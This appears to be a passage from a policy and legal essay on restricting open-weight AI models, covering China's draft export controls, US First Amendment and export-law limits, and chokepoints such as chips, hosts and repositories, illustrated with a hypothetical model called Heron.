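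Open weights can also serve security as Beijing understands it. A ministry or army that holds the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut it off. The Anthropic shutdown in June shows that being cut off is a reasonable worry. An engineer at Z.ai also told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because only the United States has the computing power to use them against China on a threatening scale, and it already has better ones. This argument is less convincing for criminals, who don't need to serve millions of users. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson cite a report from the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

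Chinese lawyers and officials had discussed limits for some time. At a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, the law professor Chen Bing proposed three levels of restriction. Developers would file a notice for ordinary open-source technology, pass a security assessment for frontier technology, and in principle not publish technology that bears directly on national security. The legal scholar Huang Li proposed a ban on publishing weights that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems.

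Reuters reported on 7 July that the Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. According to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), the options went as far as barring public release. Ten days later Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, which many people thought settled the matter. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagreed because Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two goals. He doubted that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because the state already watches the internet closely, but thought that hacking might. The rules the ministry proposed two months later support his view on hacking.

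### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of restricted and prohibited exports. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm JT&N, counts six AI technologies that companies could not export at all and 17 that they could export only with a licence. Comments closed on 15 November. On 3 December HSF Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal.

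A developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code or design of a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

- it took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten in certain respects.

No released Chinese model is thought to meet the first condition, so it currently matters least. The second, based on parameter count, already covers Kimi K3 and Alibaba's largest Qwen models, though a developer could avoid it by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk points out that counting parameters fits the very large models Chinese developers tend to build, which use only a small part of their parameters at a time and would look weaker than they are if measured by calculations. The third condition is the vaguest, because the draft mentions overall performance, particular skills, worldwide use, safety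 and training efficiency but doesn't say which organisation would do the ranking, and the usual rankings disagree. A cheap, popular model could need a licence because many people use it, even if several others are more capable.

The draft is lenient toward open releases. It exempts AI technology that is already public, so the K3 weights that Moonshot posted in July would not need a licence. Developers about to publish restricted technology would get an "automatic" licence. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the ministry's statement that such exports could go ahead after registration.

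Nobody knows yet how automatic the licence would be. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, explains that China has no established procedure for issuing automatic licences for technology. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. Chinese developers usually wait about that long anyway before posting weights, so the licence might delay them very little. Colville thinks the ministries mainly want to monitor releases, but he points out that they would also be able to delay or block any of them. A future government worried about a particular model could do this without a new law.

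China's outright bans could matter more. They cover AI technology for creating and disguising malicious code, if it meets certain benchmarks and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover models trained on what China classifies as "core data" and advanced agents used in highly sensitive settings. The automatic licence applies only to restricted technology, so a developer couldn't use it to publish prohibited technology. The wording leaves unclear whether a general-purpose model is banned if it is good at writing malicious code. None of the AI entries summarised in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) concerns help with making biological weapons, although Amodei thought Chinese cooperation was most likely on that danger.

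The exemption for published technology also creates a perverse incentive. A developer that posts a model before the rules take effect stays outside them, which ChinaTalk sees as a reason to hurry. DeepSeek released DeepInfer, software that helps models run faster, four days after the ministries announced the draft, though it may have planned that date long before. Like competition, such a deadline could lead developers to shorten safety testing.

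### What Chinese developers must already do

One part of the announcement took effect on 16 October and applies until the final list replaces it. Companies must register with the ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and must also register exports they had already started. Registration covers transfers of ownership, permission for foreigners to use technology located in China, and changes of control to a foreign owner. JT&N puts licensing model weights in the second category. An open licence gives that permission to everyone, so a new open release of a large model seems to be covered, and developers have acted as if it is. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a state-media report that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and foreign licensing.

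Moonshot's next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, shows how the steps fit together. It is a further-trained K3, so it should be about the same size and above the 2-trillion limit. The exemption for published technology would hardly cover the new weights, because only the old ones were already public. Moonshot announced the model and posted its weights within three weeks of 16 October, while the registration duty was in force. Under the draft, Moonshot would also have needed a licence, probably an automatic one, unless the model's hacking capabilities had put it on the prohibited list. Neither the registration duty nor the draft would require much of Moonshot after the upload, because both control the transfer abroad and not what happens to the copies.

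Ding and Anderson report that Tencent, like Moonshot, reduced its new model's hacking capabilities before release, and that Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Both decisions are plausible responses to the draft, but the timing alone can't prove the connection. American officials and the developers' own customers were also worried about hacking. Alibaba had a commercial reason too, since its managers and engineers had reportedly disagreed in January over whether to publish everything or earn more from selling access.

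If the draft did prompt these changes, then even before becoming law it had an effect on open models that no American measure has had. But developers have to judge for themselves whether a model passes. CNAS warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, some of those judgments will be wrong, and a model that passes by mistake will spread around the world.

### The same release under three sets of rules

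The table shows how the rules as of December 2026 and the Chinese draft would apply to five hypothetical cases. The developer is based in the United States for the American column and in China for the Chinese column, and offers the model in Europe in both cases. None of the models uses sensitive Chinese data or ranks in a world top ten, and the open ones have ordinary open-source licences. Each of the last four took 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train.

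| Release | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open model | Lawful, with a copyright policy and a summary of training data | Lawful | Lawful, with no special licence |
| Open model, 1 trillion parameters | Conditional on the systemic-risk duties | Lawful | Lawful, with no special licence |
| Open model, 2.8 trillion parameters | Conditional on the systemic-risk duties | Lawful | Now: register first. Draft: automatic licence |
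| The same open model, with hacking technology on the draft's prohibited list | Conditional, and the developer must reduce the risk | Lawful, unless Commerce intervenes first | Now: register first. Draft: barred |
| Hosted service only, 2.8 trillion parameters, without the prohibited technology | Conditional on the systemic-risk duties | Lawful, unless Commerce cuts off foreign users | Lawful, with no export licence |

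The second and third models differ only in size. They are treated the same in Europe but differently in China, where the compute threshold is ten times higher. A model can therefore count as a systemic risk in Europe without needing a licence in China.

The last row shows the sharpest difference between the two largest AI powers. China's draft would require an export licence to give foreigners a restricted model's weights, but not to sell them access through an app or online service, because the company keeps control of the weights. In June the American government did nearly the opposite, cutting off a hosted service while leaving published weights alone. China's approach makes more sense if the worry is losing control of a model. The American approach is easier to apply because it targets companies that can still comply with an order.

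## Whether limits on publication would be lawful and would work

If the United States barred developers from publishing certain weights, courts might treat the ban as censorship, and people could copy the files anyway.

### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. If weights are speech, a law requiring developers to get a licence before posting them would be a prior restraint.

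People who think model weights are speech usually begin with *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a case about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission to share it, and the department refused to let him share either the source code or a paper describing the program. A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein because cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The court did not decide whether this also applied to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

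*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) points out that this opinion has no legal force. The court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the government settled before they could rule. Other courts still found the reasoning persuasive. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming, but it sent the case back to a lower court to weigh that protection against the government's security interests. In 2001 a third court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

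Source code gets only limited protection when the government regulates what the code does. Weights have a weaker claim to protection, because people don't write or read them. A programmer can follow a few lines of Python at a glance, but Rozenshtein notes that even a skilled engineer can't tell what a list of weights means without running the model or analysing it with special tools. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written in 2024 about a California bill that the governor later vetoed, adds that weights almost never express anyone's thoughts, because a training process produces them.

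Rozenshtein argues that open weights don't count as speech just because researchers learn a great deal from studying them. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who points out that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. If it did, the First Amendment would cover almost every object. Scientific data is a better comparison for defenders of open weights, since people also publish it without being able to read it directly. Rozenshtein accepts that the law may protect such data, but thinks weights are different because people mainly use them to make a computer do something.

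Another article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be "pure speech" themselves. Whether they are speech determines how much the government has to prove to justify limiting their publication.

| How a court treats weights | What the government must show | Prospects for a rule against models with proven weapons skills |
|---|---|---|
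| As a machine part | A rational reason for the rule | Very good |
| As a tool that people also use for expression | An important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas, and a restriction no broader than that aim requires | Good |
| As pure speech | A compelling aim, and no less restrictive way to achieve it | Poor, unless the danger is grave and well documented |

The middle option seems most likely. Salib (2024) argues that an AI system's answers are not protected speech, because neither its developer nor its user has thought or endorsed them. But he argues that the First Amendment still applies, less strictly, to rules on tools that help people speak. Rozenshtein also makes an exception for rules that prevent people from using models at all. In 2024 he could say that most users didn't need the weights, because they used closed models or ran models in the cloud. Open-weight models have since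 become far more popular, so a rule that also stopped cloud companies from running them would affect many more users.

Whether a limit on publishing weights is lawful may depend more on the limit's purpose than on the nature of weights. A rule against publishing models that can help make a biological weapon concerns what the model can do, while a rule against models that repeat the Chinese government's account of the Tiananmen Square massacre concerns ideas. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Lawmakers who want to restrict Chinese models will find rules based on tests of hacking ability much easier to defend in court than rules based on measures of political bias.

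### What a licensing scheme would need

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme. Vagle supports this with an argument about export controls, in a passage that appears in Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update*. Vagle argues that these controls are the only realistic tool the government has now. If the government used them against open weights and lost in court, it would have no way to regulate releases in the near term, and Congress might lose interest in writing a better law. If it won, it could restrict models with few checks on its power.

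The Supreme Court described the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state law that required cinemas to submit films to censors before screening them. The table applies these protections to weights.

| Protection | What it could mean for weights | How export controls work now |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | The law names the dangerous skills and the tests for them | A letter can single out one company without explaining the danger |
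| A short deadline | The agency must decide within weeks | A restriction lasts until the department lifts it |
| Burden of proof on the government | The agency must convince a judge that the release is dangerous | The company must apply for permission |
| Quick access to a court | A judge rules before a delay turns into a ban | Federal law exempts most decisions from the usual court review of agencies |

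The June 2026 order to Anthropic shows why clear standards matter. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners from every country and didn't say what military use it feared. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that a senior White House official, Emil Michael, expects the government to use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". Cato worries that a future administration could punish a developer for a model it considered "too woke". A developer that needed a licence from the same officials would have good reason to avoid annoying them.

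The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants the government to be able to restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Cato agrees that such power needs limits, which suggests that a law with these protections could attract support from both sides.

Short deadlines are harder to apply to weights than to films. A censor can watch a film in an evening, but a tester may need weeks to find out how much a model could help someone make a virus. If the agency runs out of time and the developer publishes a dangerous model, nobody can undo the release. An unjustified delay costs the developer money and makes users wait, but a court can end it. That difference is a fair argument for allowing perhaps two months instead of two weeks. It doesn't justify an open-ended delay, which would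 let officials block a release without having to prove that it was dangerous.

### Why export law usually stops at publication

Export controls restrict the movement of goods, services, technology and information across borders (Cremean 2026). They can also cover giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Weights probably count as technology, according to the Harvard Law Review. But the Commerce Department's regulations exclude software that is already widely available, partly to respect free access to information. When a developer posts weights publicly, they become available abroad and fall within this exclusion at the same time.

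To control publication, the department would first have to add weights to its list of controlled items, as the rescinded Biden rule would have done for closed models. It would then have to write an exception to the exclusion for published material, as it has done for some encryption software and, in a 2020 rule, for files ready to feed into a 3D printer to make a gun. The rule on gun files is a useful precedent because the files, like weights, matter mainly for what a machine does with them. Finally, the department would have to reach the developer before the weights are uploaded.

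The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also gives the president emergency powers over foreign transactions. But the Act bars controls on "informational materials", according to Harvard Law Review. Federal judges relied on that limit in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. In its lawsuit over the June 2026 order, Legion argued that Anthropic's Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials too.

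The Supreme Court narrowed these powers further in February 2026, when it struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under the Act. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, thinks the decision may limit presidents' use of delegated powers well beyond trade. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court's recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. A new law from Congress would be much easier to defend in court than another emergency order, but it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

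None of this would stop a Chinese company from publishing. An American who downloads Kimi K3 is importing the model, so American export law is of little use. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls it "puzzling" that officials considered using export controls on an import.

### Where a government can act

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only "at the right chokepoints". A government might step in at several points, from the chips used to train a model to the copies on people's computers.

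| Point of control | Who must obey | What a rule could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud computing for training | Chipmakers and data-centre owners | Some of the largest training runs | Smuggled chips, foreign data centres, more efficient training |
| Decision to publish | Developers in the country | The first upload | Foreign releases and leaks |
| Repositories | Websites that offer the files | Easy downloads | Foreign websites and file-sharing networks |
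| Commercial hosts | Companies that run models for customers | Much of the use of very large models | Foreign hosts and private machines |
| Business users | Government suppliers and regulated companies | Known use in their products | Altered copies under other names |
| Individual copies | Anyone the police can identify | Very little | Almost everything |

Controls on chips act earliest, and they affect closed models as much as open ones. The think tank FDD (2025) argues that restricting chips, advanced memory and networking equipment delays China's frontier models and makes them worse. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but points out that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive models by using that power more efficiently. These views are compatible. If controls halve a developer's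 computing power and better methods double its efficiency, the developer can do as much as before, but it could have done twice as much without the controls.

Some chips also get past the controls. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports the White House science adviser's claim that Moonshot got advanced chips both directly and through data centres in Thailand. Another Just Security article concludes that export controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open releases let people everywhere build on each other's work.

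A rule could keep model weights from the public only if it applied before the developer published them. Such a rule would cover only developers that the government can punish, and it would fail if somebody leaked the file. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put the weights on a file-sharing network. An earlier article in Just Security warns that an export licence would also end open access, by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse by Americans.

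Rules for repositories mostly make models less convenient to obtain. An American website would obey an order to remove a model, but a site in another country could keep offering it. Someone with a one-gigabit connection could download all 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 in about three and a half hours. A takedown would still help against casual misuse, since a person who has to search for an unofficial copy may give up or download one that someone has tampered with.

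Commercial hosts are a better target, because most people who use the largest models rent access to them. The Supreme Court upheld a similar rule in January 2025, the TikTok law, which barred American platforms from carrying the app under Chinese ownership but did not penalize individual users (The Nation, 2025). The Court relied on the risk that China would collect Americans' data. That reasoning applies to a model running on Moonshot's servers, but not to the same weights running on an American company's machines, which send no data to China.

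Just Security's call for testing standards suggests restricting hosts through a Commerce Department programme that covers foreign technology. The department used it in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and in January 2025 to restrict Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. The department could likewise name one developer, such as Moonshot, or set rules for a whole class of models. But the programme relies on the same emergency powers, which don't cover informational materials, an objection that didn't arise for car parts. A law like the one Congress passed for TikTok would be legally safer.

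Governments can influence which models businesses use without banning any, by refusing to buy from companies that use untested ones. Just Security describes how voluntary federal guidance on protecting sensitive information became a condition in defence contracts. Guidance on testing models could become a condition in the same way. But a supplier may not know which model is inside a tool it buys, such as Kimi K2.5 inside Composer 2. Without a duty to disclose the original model, a purchasing rule would work only for tools that are labelled honestly.

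Police can do little about a copy of a model on someone's own computer until they suspect a crime. A law could make possession illegal, but enforcing it would mean searching private machines for files that most owners use harmlessly. Punishing people who use a model in an attack would intrude far less.

### One foreign model, three rules

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on what the government wants to achieve.

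Suppose a foreign developer publishes a model called Heron, which has two trillion parameters, is four months behind the best closed models and is good at hacking. Suppose also that cloud companies would handle 80% of its use in the United States, businesses would run 15% on their own machines and individuals would account for the rest. Congress is considering three laws:

- a ban on distributing, hosting or using Heron in the United States;
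- a test that every near-frontier model, American or foreign, must pass before anyone can sell access to it or use it in a business;
- limits on hosting and procurement, under which large hosts must identify customers and keep logs, and government suppliers can't use Heron without approval.

| Aim | Ban | Test before market access | Limits on hosting and procurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing rivals | Stops American companies from building on Heron, but not foreign ones | Stops companies from gaining American customers by skipping the test | Hardly any effect |
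| Preventing misuse | Stops people who obey the law | Finds flaws before most businesses adopt the model | Makes attacks through American hosts easier to detect |
| Assigning responsibility | Makes hosting or using Heron a clear breach | Records what the host knew about the danger | Leaves a victim with logs and a company to sue |

The 80% figure overstates how much the hosting rule can do. An attacker who wants to avoid detection will probably be in the other 20%, or in another country, so the rule can cover most of a model's use and still miss most of the danger.

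#### The ban and displacement

A ban would send many users to other foreign models, and people could keep using copies of Heron that they had already downloaded. American startups would lose a cheap model that their foreign competitors could still build on. Congress would also have to decide whether the ban covered fine-tuned versions and small models distilled from Heron's answers. People could evade a ban on the original alone by changing it slightly, but companies could unknowingly break a ban that covered everything descended from Heron.

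If Congress banned American developers from publishing similar models, even more of the world would build on foreign ones, and that dependence has risks. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads China's proposed export controls as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

Supporters of a ban could reply that keeping a weapon out of reach is worth losing some business. That is a poor argument for banning a hacking model already online, because someone in another country could use Heron to attack an American hospital without breaking the American ban. It would be a good argument if Heron could help amateurs make a pandemic virus and its developer's own government also acted before publication.

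#### The test and the incumbents

A compulsory test could protect the largest companies from competition. They can afford to prepare for it, but a foreign developer that gives its model away has little reason to pay to enter the American market. If Heron's developer didn't apply, the closed laboratories would lose a competitor without having to improve their own models.

The government could avoid much of this by paying for and running the tests itself. It can download Heron, but it needs the developer's help to examine a closed model. An article in Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a solid federal testing operation, including regular tests of Chinese models. The main obstacle may be officials' reluctance to publish the results. Its author, who formerly led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that government testers examined DeepSeek's R1 within a week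 of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. A deadline of the kind First Amendment law requires would help here too.

A Just Security article opposing a ban proposes testing models for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, applying the same rules to American and Chinese models. It describes special treatment of Chinese models as disguised protectionism. China would find it hard to object to the tests in principle, since it already requires companies to pass a government review, focused on content, before offering AI models to the public there.

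Even if the same rules applied to every developer, a closed model could pass because its developer monitors its use, while an open model with the same capabilities failed. This would favour closed companies, but it reflects a real difference in risk. The rules would become unfair if the threshold were so low that it caught models whose capabilities were already widely available.

A testing law would do more than the other two laws to protect developers' safety margins, because no company could gain American customers by skipping the test. Companies could still compete by cutting whatever the test didn't measure, and foreign companies could still take risks to win customers elsewhere.

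#### Limits on hosts and other states' cooperation

Limits on American hosts work only as far as American authority extends. A customer who doesn't want to identify himself could use Heron through a host in another country. If foreign hosts were also cheaper because they kept no logs, honest customers might switch to them too, and American hosts would lose business without anyone being safer.

Other countries may not want to join an American ban. Tridgell and colleagues also ask what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. After both Americans and foreigners lost access to Anthropic's models in June, a government in Europe or Asia might reasonably prefer a model that neither Washington nor Beijing could switch off. It would then have less reason to join the ban, though it might accept a rule requiring hosts to keep logs.

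One reply is that a rule can be useful even if some countries don't adopt it. Few places have enough advanced chips to run very large models for many customers, so an agreement among the main ones would cover a lot of the market. The United States and nine other governments already share testing methods through an international network, and Just Security would extend this to joint assessments. Its proposal for common tests goes further, with a neutral international body that China would help set up and whose results all governments would accept.

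Cooperation would still not cover smaller models that run on a single machine. As developers make models more efficient, more of Heron's skills will fit on such machines, and hosts will control a smaller share of their use. Limits on hosting may therefore provide a few years in which to repair vulnerable software, but as a permanent policy they would cover less each year.
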